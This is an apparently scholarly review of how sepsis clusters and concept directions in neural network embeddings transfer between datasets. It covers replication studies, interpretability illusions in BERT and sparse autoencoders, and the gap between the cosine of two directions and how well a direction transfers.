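Researchers have repeatedly tried to replicate a set of subgroups in sepsis, a life-threatening failure of organs caused by the body's response to an infection. Seymour, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) clustered 20,189 American patients from the SENECA study into four types, which they called phenotypes, using 29 routine measurements from the first six hours in hospital. Alpha patients had the least organ dysfunction, and beta patients were older, with more chronic illness and kidney problems. Gamma patients had more inflammation, and delta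 patients had low blood pressure and signs of liver damage. According to the review *Aiming for precision*, 33% of the patients were alpha, 27% beta, 27% gamma and 13% delta.

Later researchers often assigned new patients to the nearest published mean. *Prospective validation of clinical sepsis phenotypes* (Demerle, Kennedy and colleagues, 2020) classified 549 patients from 12 Pennsylvania hospitals this way, 27% as alpha and 25% as beta. These shares are fairly close to the original ones, but a similar population would give similar shares even if sepsis were a continuum.

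*Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes* (Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues, June 2026) is the newest and most direct test. It covers 48,246 hospital visits in Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo, and uses the original inclusion criteria and nearly the same measurements. Yoon and colleagues gave every patient two labels, one from the nearest SENECA mean and one from clustering the site's own patients into four groups.

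They compared the labels with two scores that equal 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa compares the labels of individual patients after the clusters have been matched, while the adjusted Rand index compares pairs of patients and needs no matching. The lower half of the table shows 28-day in-hospital mortality for the SENECA types, as assigned by the nearest mean at the three European sites:

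| | SENECA | Stockholm | Oxford | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or visits | 20,189 | 30,865 | 15,575 | 1,806 |
| Cohen's kappa | | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Adjusted Rand index | | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Mortality, alpha | 2% | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Mortality, beta | 5% | 13% | 14% | 19% |
| Mortality, gamma | 15% | 19% | 12% | 18% |
| Mortality, delta | 32% | 33% | 21% | 44% |

Agreement was poor at all three sites. Mortality was still lowest for alpha and highest for delta everywhere, so a study of only these two types might have appeared to validate the phenotypes. But gamma patients had three times the mortality of beta patients in SENECA and slightly lower mortality than beta patients in Oxford and Oslo.

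All three sites' own clusters included one of older patients with kidney problems, much like beta but with more inflammation. No site had a separate cluster like gamma, whose features were spread over several of the assigned types. Stockholm and Oxford each had a cluster of younger patients with low blood counts, which was not among the SENECA types and did not appear in Oslo.

Unstable clustering is probably not the whole explanation. Yoon and colleagues assigned Stockholm's patients to Oxford's clusters, using the 26 measurements available everywhere, and compared the result with Stockholm's own clusters. The adjusted Rand index was 0.57. It was 0.30 when they used SENECA's clusters instead of Oxford's. K-means therefore found fairly similar groups in Oxford and Stockholm, but less similar ones in SENECA.

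Differences in the data may have contributed. In SENECA, more than half of the values were missing for 12 of the 29 measurements, and the European sites had to replace the measurement of one type of white blood cell with that of another. Each site also standardised its measurements with its own averages. This can move patients to another cluster when the mix of patients changes, as re-centring an anchor can. Yoon and colleagues add that four may be the wrong number of clusters, and that patients may arrive at different stages of the illness.

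The result conflicts with the original study, which found the types again in patients from clinical trials and in patients with pneumonia. But later trial data also raise doubts. In *Treatment effect of intravenous high-dose selenium in sepsis phenotypes*, a reanalysis of a trial, early mortality among alpha patients was 20.8%, compared with 5% to 16% in the original publication. Long-term mortality did not differ detectably between the four types.

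These studies clustered clinical measurements, whereas Chen clusters a network's embeddings, which might give more stable groups. Boussina, Wardi and colleagues (2023) found more consistent sepsis clusters in learned representations than in the clinical features. However, Yoon and colleagues cite that work as one of two studies in which sepsis types were hard to reproduce. The other, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), explored continuous "disease axes" as an alternative to distinct clusters. Anchor directions would fit that view of sepsis, since a projection is a position along an axis.

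### What each outcome means for the anchor

If a group recurs with a similar mean and the cohorts have similar proportions, the source anchor should be close to the one estimated from the target's own patients. The hospital can then reuse it, provided the other groups haven't moved either. The sepsis results suggest checking each cluster separately, because the overall score can be low even when one group did recur.

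If the same groups appear in the target cohort in different proportions, the cluster means are still usable, but the anchors may need to be recalculated because the centre of mass has moved. Assigning each patient to the nearest mean can misestimate the new proportions. Suppose two groups lie three standard deviations apart and make up 90% and 10% of the target cohort. Nearest-mean assignment puts 15% of patients in the small group, and about two in five of these belong to the large one. Fitting a mixture model to the target patients with the group means and spreads held fixed, so that only the proportions can change, would give better estimates.

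If the group is absent, the hospital can still calculate projections, but it should not describe patients with high values as members of the group. The source's centre of mass also includes the missing patients, so every other anchor points partly away from a kind of patient the hospital doesn't treat. The hospital can remove the missing group from the centre of mass and recalculate the remaining anchors. If it instead clusters its own patients into the same number of groups, the algorithm will replace the missing group with some other cluster, as happened with gamma in Stockholm and Oxford.

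## Whether a direction keeps its meaning on another dataset

Even if a hospital reuses an anchor exactly as published, the resulting heatmaps may look different from the source cohort's. An anchor that correlated with age and cancer in one study might correlate with kidney function in another. This can happen because the encoder represents the new patients differently, or only because the new patients vary in other ways.

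### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, distinguish three ways in which embeddings can represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving in that direction leads to more and more cases with the concept.
- A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but it works only in the region where the embeddings of one dataset lie.
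- A local concept is a cluster of similar cases. Cases near one another share the concept, but there is no direction along which it keeps becoming more common.

If age is a global concept, older patients lie further along the age direction in every hospital. If it is a dataset-level concept, that trend may appear only in the source cohort.

Chen's cluster anchors represent a cluster, which is a local region, by the direction from the average patient to that cluster. Suppose the source cluster contains patients with heart failure and lies at (1, 0) relative to the average patient. If another hospital has patients with severe infections at (3, 0.2), their projection on the anchor, after scaling to unit length, is 0.998, even though they lie far from the original cluster and may have little in common with it.

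### One neuron with three apparent meanings

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, can represent a sentence as an embedding of 768 numbers. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four collections of text, or corpora, through the same unmodified model. Each of the 768 coordinates is a neuron of the last layer, and also a direction in the embedding space. To interpret a neuron, they read the ten sentences in a corpus with the highest values on it. These are the kinds of sentences they found for neuron 221:

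| Corpus | Sentences with the highest values |
|---|---|
| questions from Quora | questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | historical events, with the date at the start |
| online novels | characters taking an object out of a bag or pocket |

Someone who had read only the Quora sentences could easily have concluded that the neuron detects questions about songs.

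To find out how common this is, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences had the highest values on some direction or were chosen at random. Two people judged each set.

| Sentences shown | Number annotated | Both found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| highest on a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| highest on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
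| drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. The paper reports 25 annotated neurons, but its counts for the separate corpora also add up to 25, so the average is probably based on fewer than 25 neurons.

Random directions produced patterns as often as individual neurons did. This is the more worrying result for anchors, because an anchor, like a random direction, combines many coordinates. A clear pattern among the cases with the highest projections is therefore weak evidence that the network represents the concept suggested by the pattern along that direction.

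Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the changing patterns mainly to two properties of the embeddings. The corpora lie in largely separate regions, so a linear classifier could distinguish them with high accuracy. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction in a corpus tend to share a topic. Unusual sentences also contributed. The most distant 1% of the Quora sentences supplied 48% of the highest values. But the patterns still changed from corpus to corpus after the researchers removed the unusual sentences.

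The annotators' imagination also affected the results. One found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6. Feature heatmaps largely avoid this problem because they show recorded features, such as age, instead of patterns that someone noticed. Clinical cohorts also tend to overlap more than Quora questions and novels do. The Rotterdam and German breast cancer patients, for example, had similar ages and numbers of affected nodes, so a direction seems less likely to change meaning so abruptly between them.

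### Trends along the whole range

Another analysis in the BERT study is closer to a feature heatmap. For each neuron, the researchers divided a corpus into five equal groups, from the neuron's lowest values to its highest. They counted how often each of 915 common tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) appeared in each group, and noted whether the count rose or fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest.

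| The trend is steady in | Share of neuron-token pairs |
|---|---|
| one given corpus | 23% to 30% |
| two given corpora | 7% to 11% |
| three given corpora | 3% to 4% |
| all four | 1.9% |

If the trends in the four corpora were unrelated, we would expect about 0.5% in the last row (the product of the four separate shares), but the actual figure is 1.9%. Five counts in random order would rise or fall steadily 1.7% of the time, but that figure applies to a single corpus. Most of the pairs in the last row also have trends that run the same way in all four corpora (1.6 of the 1.9 percentage points), whereas four unrelated trends would agree only one time in eight. BERT therefore seems to have some global directions. The tokens with the most trends were very common ones, such as "can" and "is".

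Still, a trend in one corpus is a poor predictor of the trend in another. Of the pairs with a steady trend in the Wikipedia passages, 48% also had one in the other Wikipedia sample and 33% had one in the novels, compared with 27% of all pairs in the novels. Among pairs with steady trends in both the passages and the novels, about a fifth apparently rose in one and fell in the other.

These figures probably understate how many directions are global. A token that appears 100 times in a corpus appears only about 20 times per group, so noise can easily obscure a real trend. Similarly, a trend may be missing from a small hospital's heatmap only because there are too few patients.

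### Image neurons labelled with two datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found a similar problem in a network that classifies photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and cornfields. They used NetDissect, which needs images in which people have marked the objects. It compares the area where a neuron is highly active with the area each concept covers, and labels the neuron with the concept that overlaps best. The overlap score, called intersection over union, is the shared area divided by the area that either covers.

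One study compared the labels that 123 neurons received when the probe dataset was ADE20k and when it was Pascal. About half the neurons received very different labels (60 according to the paper's main text, 69 according to its appendix). Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

Some of the changes may come from the datasets' contents. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images, and NetDissect can assign only concepts that people have marked. If a neuron responds to some shape that horses and pool tables share, its label will depend on which of the two is more common in the dataset.

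A neuron could also have several meanings. To check this, Ramaswamy and colleagues scored each neuron's label from one dataset on the other dataset. For all but seven of the 69 neurons, the scores were below 0.04, the usual cutoff, so they concluded that this was mostly not the cause. However, the check can miss a rare concept. Suppose a neuron responds to every pool table and every horse, but horses make up only 2% of the area where it is active. Its score for "horse" is then 0.02, which is below the cutoff.

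They conclude that such explanations apply only to images like those in the probe dataset, and recommend probe data that resemble the network's training data. That recommendation suits a developer who wants to describe what the network learned, but a hospital that wants to know what an anchor means for its own patients needs plots of those patients.

### Looking only at the highest values

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) believe the illusion in the BERT result also arose partly because the researchers looked only at the sentences with the highest values. Suppose a neuron responds to dogs and cats but to no other animals. If we look only at the images that activate it, "animal" describes them as well as "pet" does. To rule out "animal", we have to look at an image of another animal, such as a bear, and see that the neuron is inactive.

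They added wrong labels to test 18 ways of scoring an explanation. For each neuron, they took the correct concept and labeled random extra inputs as examples of it until the number of examples doubled, which should make a good score fall. The score that considers only highly activating inputs did not fall for any neuron. Five scores passed both this test and the opposite one, which removes half of the correct labels: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve.

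Judging a direction only by the examples with the highest values can also make a broad concept look narrow. *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a direction for roundness, applied to shapes that change gradually from squares to circles. The direction responds to everything round but most strongly to circles, so someone who saw only the top examples would call it "circle". *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, 2024), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, reduces this risk by also sampling examples with lower values.

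Anchor plots have the same advantage, because a heatmap covers every projection from the lowest to the highest. Roundness would appear as a gradual trend. This helps the analyst avoid misreading the direction within one cohort, but it helps less when the cohort changes. The token trends also used the whole range, and most did not hold in a second corpus. Although NetDissect uses intersection over union, which passed both tests, about half of its labels still changed. Oikarinen and colleagues did not test their explanation on BERT, and they recommend confirming explanations on several datasets.

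### An age anchor where everyone is over 80

Even a plot of the whole range shows only the range that a cohort has. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. The first rises by 1 for each decade of age above 60. The second is 0 for average kidney function and rises as the kidneys get worse. In a general cohort with its centre of mass at (0, 0), the anchor (1, 0) tracks age, because patients under 60 have negative projections and older patients have positive ones. A hospital then applies this anchor on a ward where everyone is over 80:

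| Patient | Embedding | Projection with the published centre | Projection with the ward's own centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82, average kidneys | (2.2, 0) | 1.00 | -0.51 |
| 82, poor kidneys | (2.2, 2) | 0.74 | -0.51 |
| 94, average kidneys | (3.4, 0) | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 94, poor kidneys | (3.4, 2) | 0.86 | 0.51 |

With the published centre, the two patients with average kidney function have the same projection despite being twelve years apart in age, and most of the variation comes from kidney function. If the bins divide the observed range equally, as in Chen's SUPPORT plot, they will stretch the values from 0.74 to 1.00 across the whole heatmap. Kidney function may then top the ranking of features, and a reader could conclude that the anchor represents kidney function, although neither the encoder nor the anchor has changed. In this example, using the ward's own centre makes the projection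 track age again.

Re-centring does not help if the anchor combines several features. Suppose a patient's position along the anchor is their age in decades plus half their kidney score, where the kidney score has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to age. The cohorts differ only in the standard deviation of age, which is 15 years in the general cohort and 4 years on the ward.

| Correlation of the position with | General cohort | Over-80s ward |
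|---|---|---|
| age | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| kidney score | 0.32 | 0.78 |

The ranking of the two features reverses between the cohorts, although a decade of age moves a patient equally far along the anchor in both. A regression of position on both features would give the same coefficients in each cohort. When an association weakens in a narrow cohort, it is therefore better to compare coefficients before concluding that the direction has lost its meaning.

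Age would be a true dataset-level concept if the encoder stopped distinguishing ages above 80, perhaps because its training data included few such patients. The coefficient for age would then drop to about zero on the ward. The analyst can also test this directly by adding five years to each patient's recorded age, encoding the same patients again and checking whether they move along the anchor. Unlike a heatmap, this test does not depend on which other features vary with age in the cohort.

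### Sparse autoencoder features

Much of the newer work on directions in language models uses sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite each embedding as a combination of a few "features" from a list of thousands or even a million. Each feature has its own direction and is inactive for most inputs. Researchers usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with neurons.

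Some of these features appear to be global. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as reporting that many features respond to the same concept in several languages and in both text and images. Those are much larger changes in data than a change from one hospital to another. But "many" is too vague to show how likely a given feature is to keep its meaning on another dataset.

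Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, tested a single concept in Google's Gemma 2, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They used one set of questions about text passages to select the features that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions, then applied them to four other datasets. The best features were right about 80% of the time on the original type of question, compared with about 90% for a linear classifier trained on the embeddings. On the other datasets, several features worked well on equations with missing values but badly on yes-or-no questions, and the linear classifier did badly on questions about celebrities.

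Heindrich and colleagues did find features in an earlier layer that worked for the yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities, but they were different from the features selected on the original dataset. A feature that looked like "answerable" on that dataset had apparently captured only one kind of answerability.

Broader comparisons also disagree. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reported that classifiers built on these features lost much of their accuracy on shifted data, while *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that the features did better than the original embeddings on shifted images. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that training guarantees neither result, because a sparse autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct the embeddings in its training set.

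A 2026 experiment comes close to repeating the BERT study. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, evaluated the same features on four corpora: the Pile and C4, which they treat as general web text, Wikipedia, and computer code. One language model described each feature and another used the description to predict which texts would activate it. They then measured whether the same features scored well in every corpus, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency and values below 0.5 are poor:

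| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| the corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| only the random draw of examples from one corpus | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Consistency was poor across corpora, but just as poor or worse when the corpus stayed the same. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from noisy scoring, and the experiment does not show that the features changed meaning. The descriptions stayed similar by automatic measures, which might point to stable meanings, although such measures can miss important differences. Bolukbasi and colleagues' comparison with random sentences did not measure this noise. They could have learned more about it by also comparing two samples from the same corpus.

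A feature can also respond to less than its name suggests. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated a feature, then checked whether the new texts activated it too. Of 1,347 features that looked easy to interpret, 82 (6%) responded to half of the new texts or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for texts that did activate it. Most features responded to most of the new texts, but the study excluded rare features and those that did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples.

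### Tissue images from other hospitals and scanners

The most encouraging medical result comes from prostate cancer. In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of biopsy images. They then adjusted it with tissue samples on which three pathologists had each outlined growth patterns. This gave names to 69 of its 2,048 features. Without further training, the features for cribriform glands, a pattern linked to worse outcomes, detected these glands in biopsies from another hospital. A random example with the pattern scored higher than a random one without it 85% of the time.

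The features also affected the model's grades. When Zafeiriou and colleagues switched off the named features for a grade of tumour growth, 49% to 98% of the model's predictions of that grade disappeared. Switching off equally active random features always had a smaller effect. These features had advantages that a cluster anchor lacks, because pathologists' labels helped shape them and the labelled samples came from three sources.

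Other pathology research shows how a direction can represent the equipment. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) plotted five networks' embeddings of tissue slides. In four of the networks, slides grouped by scanner instead of by tissue sample, much as BERT's sentences grouped by corpus. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) compared two acquisition set-ups' images of the same 8,141 prostate tissue samples. Some sparse features mainly distinguished the set-ups, while others helped predict relapse. Removing the first kind improved predictions on images from other set-ups, but the two kinds were only partly separated.

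If a source cohort contains images from two scanners, a clustering algorithm could produce an anchor that mostly separates the scanners. In a hospital with a single scanner, the heatmap would then show whatever else varies along that direction.

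## Whether two datasets give the same direction for the same concept

A hospital that doubts a published concept anchor can estimate the direction again from its own examples of the concept, then measure agreement and transfer accuracy. Agreement is the cosine between the two directions. Transfer accuracy is how well a direction estimated on one dataset separates labelled cases in the other. Low agreement is compatible with high transfer accuracy, and studies of image and language models often find both together.

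### Two directions that detect the same thing

Most studies measure transfer accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

Two directions can detect the same concept equally well and still have a cosine of 0. For example, suppose an embedding has two coordinates, cases with the concept average 2 higher on both, and each coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) then both have an AUC of 0.92.

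The two directions rank individual cases differently, though. If half the cases have the concept, the correlation between the two scores is only 0.5. A heatmap sorts patients by their projection onto an anchor, so two anchors that detect a trait equally well could put the same patient in different columns. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found this pattern in language models. Directions for rhetorical questions from two datasets had cosines of about 0.2 to 0.4. Each direction still separated the other dataset's cases, but the two ranked cases quite differently, with few examples in common in their top and bottom fifths.

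How much accuracy survives low agreement depends on how far apart the groups are. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves this for squares and circles that come in red and blue. If we take the difference of means between red squares and red circles and apply it to the blue shapes, the distance between the blue groups shrinks in proportion to the cosine between the red and blue directions. With equal noise in every direction, the AUC would be:

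| Distance between the groups (standard deviations) | Own direction | Cosine 0.8 | Cosine 0.5 | Cosine 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Two directions that agree closely can still transfer poorly when the noise is unequal across coordinates. Suppose the concept adds 2 to the first coordinate only, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 10 in the second. The direction (1, 0) has an AUC of 0.92. The direction (0.9, 0.44) has a cosine of 0.9 with (1, 0), but its AUC is 0.61 because it picks up noise from the second coordinate.

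Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, recommend a cosine that takes the spread of the target data into account:

$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v)=\frac{u^\top\Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}}$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the target embeddings. The formula gives the correlation between the target cases' scores along u and along v. The weighted cosine is 0.5 for the pair with an ordinary cosine of 0. For the pair with an ordinary cosine of 0.9, it is 0.28 if half the cases have the concept. The weighted cosine therefore ranks the two pairs correctly by transfer accuracy, unlike the ordinary cosine.

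They tested both measures on 24 labelled text datasets, with directions from linear classifiers. The table shows how much of the variation in transfer AUC each measure accounted for (R²):

| Datasets and model | Weighted cosine | Ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| truthfulness, Llama 70B | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| gender, Llama 70B | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| general language tasks, Llama 70B | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| truthfulness, Qwen 7B | 0.99 | 0.66 |

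The weighted cosine would be less useful to a hospital than it appears from the table. Computing it requires labelled target cases, which the hospital could use to measure transfer accuracy directly. Anchors are also differences of means, and the weighted cosine is less reliable for those. R² on the truthfulness data fell from 0.98 to 0.79 when differences of means were used.

### The same concept in two image collections

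Ramaswamy and colleagues, whose neuron labels changed with the probe dataset, also estimated concept vectors on both ADE20k and Pascal. They kept the scene classifier fixed and chose 32 concepts that appear in more than 1% of the images. These are five of them, picked at random, with the mean for all 32:

| Concept | AUC within ADE20k | AUC within Pascal | Cosine between the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
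| ceiling | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| box | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| pole | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| bag | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| rock | 0.93 | 0.83 | -0.02 |
| mean of all 32 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.09 |

The paper's text gives the mean cosine as 0.078 instead of 0.087. Either way, the vectors are almost at right angles, although each detects its concept well in its own collection. The comparison does not include the AUC of vectors from one collection when applied to the other, so the vectors might still transfer.

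It also doesn't include the cosine between vectors from two halves of the same collection. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the different images and how much from estimation noise, which can be large in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A concept that appears in 1% of images would have about 60 examples in the Pascal training set. For a rough estimate, we can assume 60 images with the concept, thousands without it, and 512 coordinates with equal noise. If the estimated direction has an AUC of 0.88 on new images, two differences of means from separate samples of the same population would have a cosine of about 0.43.

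The observed value of about 0.08 is far below the calculated 0.43, so this kind of noise is probably not the whole explanation. But the calculation is for differences of means, and the method Ramaswamy and colleagues used takes its vectors from a linear classifier in its standard version. Wenkmann and Garreau compared several estimators on a network that predicts income, and the difference of means varied least for a given amount of computing time. The agreement between classifier vectors from two halves of a collection might therefore be lower than 0.43.

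Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, come closer to a baseline. They collected images from Wikimedia Commons for five concepts, such as "cat" and "bicycle", and trained linear classifiers on the embeddings from two image networks. They then did the same with Pascal images and compared the vectors.

| What changed | Cosine |
|---|---|
| only the images without the concept | 0.62 to 0.75 |
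| the whole collection, pretrained networks | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| the whole collection, fine-tuned networks | 0.2 to 0.5 |

The drop from the first row to the others suggests that changing the collection lowers agreement more than estimation noise alone does. However, the first row comes from different concepts ("sport", "fruit" and "motor vehicle"), and the images showing each concept stayed the same, so two completely fresh samples would agree less. The paper's text gives a somewhat higher range for the first row, 0.7 to 0.85, which seems to include the text models.

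Despite the low cosines, the classifiers trained on Wikimedia often worked on Pascal. In later layers, their accuracy on Pascal was 65% to 85% with the pretrained networks and 73% to 97% with the fine-tuned ones. Their accuracy on Wikimedia was 80% to 90%, and guessing would give 50%.

In one of the pretrained networks, the vectors for "cat" from the two collections were no more similar than vectors for two kinds of fruit from a single collection. Pairs of different fruits from Wikimedia, such as apple and orange, had an average cosine of 0.39, and pairs of different motor vehicles averaged 0.43. Pairs of unrelated concepts averaged 0.09.

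### Classifier weights and differences of means

Much of this evidence comes from linear classifiers, which can give different directions even when the network represents the concept the same way in both datasets. Suppose a trait raises the first coordinate by 1 and does not affect the second, and both coordinates have noise with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the noise in the two coordinates is 0.8 in cohort A, perhaps because both rise with age, and -0.8 in cohort B.

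In A, the best linear classifier subtracts part of the second coordinate to cancel the shared noise, so its weights point along (1, -0.8). In B, the best weights are (1, 0.8). The cosine between them is only 0.22. The difference of means is (1, 0) in both cohorts. These are the AUCs of the directions estimated on A:

| Direction from A | AUC on A | AUC on B |
|---|---|---|
| classifier weights, (1, -0.8) | 0.88 | 0.66 |
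| difference of means, (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The classifier does better at home because it exploits the noise pattern in A, and worse in B because that pattern has reversed.

Pahde and colleagues found the same trade-off between accuracy and direction in trained networks. They added artefacts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and calculated the true direction by comparing the embeddings of each image with and without the artefact. In all 13 convolutional layers of one type of network, and on all three of their controlled datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the classifier weights were, although the classifier separated the images better.

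With few examples, a classifier's direction can also depend on how it was trained. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers for 148 objects, using 50 images with each object and 50 without it. The embeddings had enough dimensions for a linear classifier to separate every training set perfectly, so many directions fitted equally well. The direction a classifier learns then depends on the optimisation algorithm, and two common algorithms gave noticeably different weights.

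They also showed that a vector can detect a concept largely through its surroundings. They trained a classifier to recognise horses, then collected images without horses that it had mistaken for horses. They trained a second classifier to separate these mistakes from other images, so it had never seen a labelled horse. Across all 148 objects, the second classifiers recognised the real objects 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the first classifiers. The mean cosine between the two vectors for an object was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

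If most horses in one dataset stand in fields and most horses in another stand in stables, the two "horse" vectors could point in quite different directions and each still be accurate on its own dataset. A difference of means does not solve this problem, because it would include the surroundings too, as the "female" anchor included age. Studies of classifier vectors therefore probably overstate how much a change in noise would rotate an anchor, but not how much a change in correlated traits would.

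### Skin lesions and unfamiliar image classes

Two studies report that concept explanations are robust to a change of data, but neither compares directions for the same concept estimated on different datasets. In the medical study, *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues trained 48 networks to tell melanoma from harmless moles, using 16 designs and three image collections. For each network, they estimated directions for eight signs that dermatologists look for, such as a blue-whitish veil, always using examples from a fourth collection. They then measured how strongly each network relied on these signs in each of the three collections.

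Schwinghammer and colleagues base their measure on the TCAV score, the share of a class's images for which a small step along the concept vector raises the network's output for that class. Averaged over concepts, the typical scores for two collections differed by 0.022 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest difference for a single network was 0.238. They conclude that concept knowledge largely carries over to new domains.

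The result is weak evidence about whether a second hospital would find the same vector for a blue-whitish veil, because the examples always came from the same collection. The score may also be stable because the embeddings came from a layer near the end of the network. The score depends on the part of the network after that layer. If that part were linear, a step along the vector would have the same effect on every image, so the score would be exactly 0 or 1 in any collection. For the one network whose individual scores the paper plots, most are close to 0 or 1. Averaging over several signs could also hide changes that cancel out.

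Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (*A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, 2026) tested a method that rewrites an image's embedding as a combination of named concepts. They split the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so that the training and test classes shared as few concepts as possible. The method worked almost as well on the test classes as a version trained on all classes.

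The concept directions in this experiment come from the network's embeddings of words, so they are the same whichever images the method trains on. The rule for combining them did transfer, but it had limits on other datasets. When Peirone and colleagues classified images from the rewritten embeddings instead of the originals, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 62% to 48%. It fell by a similar proportion on photographs of food, from 81% to 63%, but roughly halved on flowers, from 63% to 32%.

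### True and false statements

The most thorough tests concern truth in language models, because researchers can produce thousands of true and false statements on any topic. Each layer of a model computes an embedding of a statement, and researchers look for a direction that points from the embeddings of false statements to those of true ones.

Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that directions for truth exist and transfer between topics and sentence structures. These directions don't seem to depend on wording alone, since *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that a classifier given only the words of the statements was close to chance on most of the same datasets. But a change in wording can make transfer fail. A word-based classifier trained on statements that one number is larger than another got every statement wrong when "larger" was replaced with "smaller".

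Negation caused similar failures in the models' embeddings. Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2024 that classifiers trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" did not work on negated ones. In the same year, Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation with two directions. Along the first, g, true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain "not". Along the second, p, the sides swap when the statement is negated. The difference between true and false statements is then g + p for affirmative statements and g - p for negated ones. If g and p are at right angles, the cosine between these two differences is

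$$\frac{\|g\|^2-\|p\|^2}{\|g\|^2+\|p\|^2}$$

A classifier trained on affirmative statements should therefore work on negated ones if g is stronger than p, fail if they are equally strong, and give reversed answers if p is stronger.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found all three cases within one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. In layer 7, p accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and g for about 10%, which would give a cosine of about -0.6. In layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues analysed, each accounted for about 33%, for a cosine of 0. By the middle layers, g dominated. Consistent with this, classifiers trained on affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements but had an AUC of about 0 on negated ones, so they classified almost every true negated statement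 as false, while those trained in the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained classifiers to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, one for each of seven sets of questions covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of classifiers had a cosine similarity below 0.5 and transferred poorly. The pair with the highest similarity, above 0.7, came from two general question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and transferred well. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59.

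"Orthogonal" overstates this result. The embeddings had 3,584 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even a cosine of 0.3 would be strong evidence that the directions share something. Azizian and colleagues also trained classifiers that use only a few coordinates, and found that most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of these coordinates. This low overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because training can select any of several coordinates that carry the same information, like (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first example.

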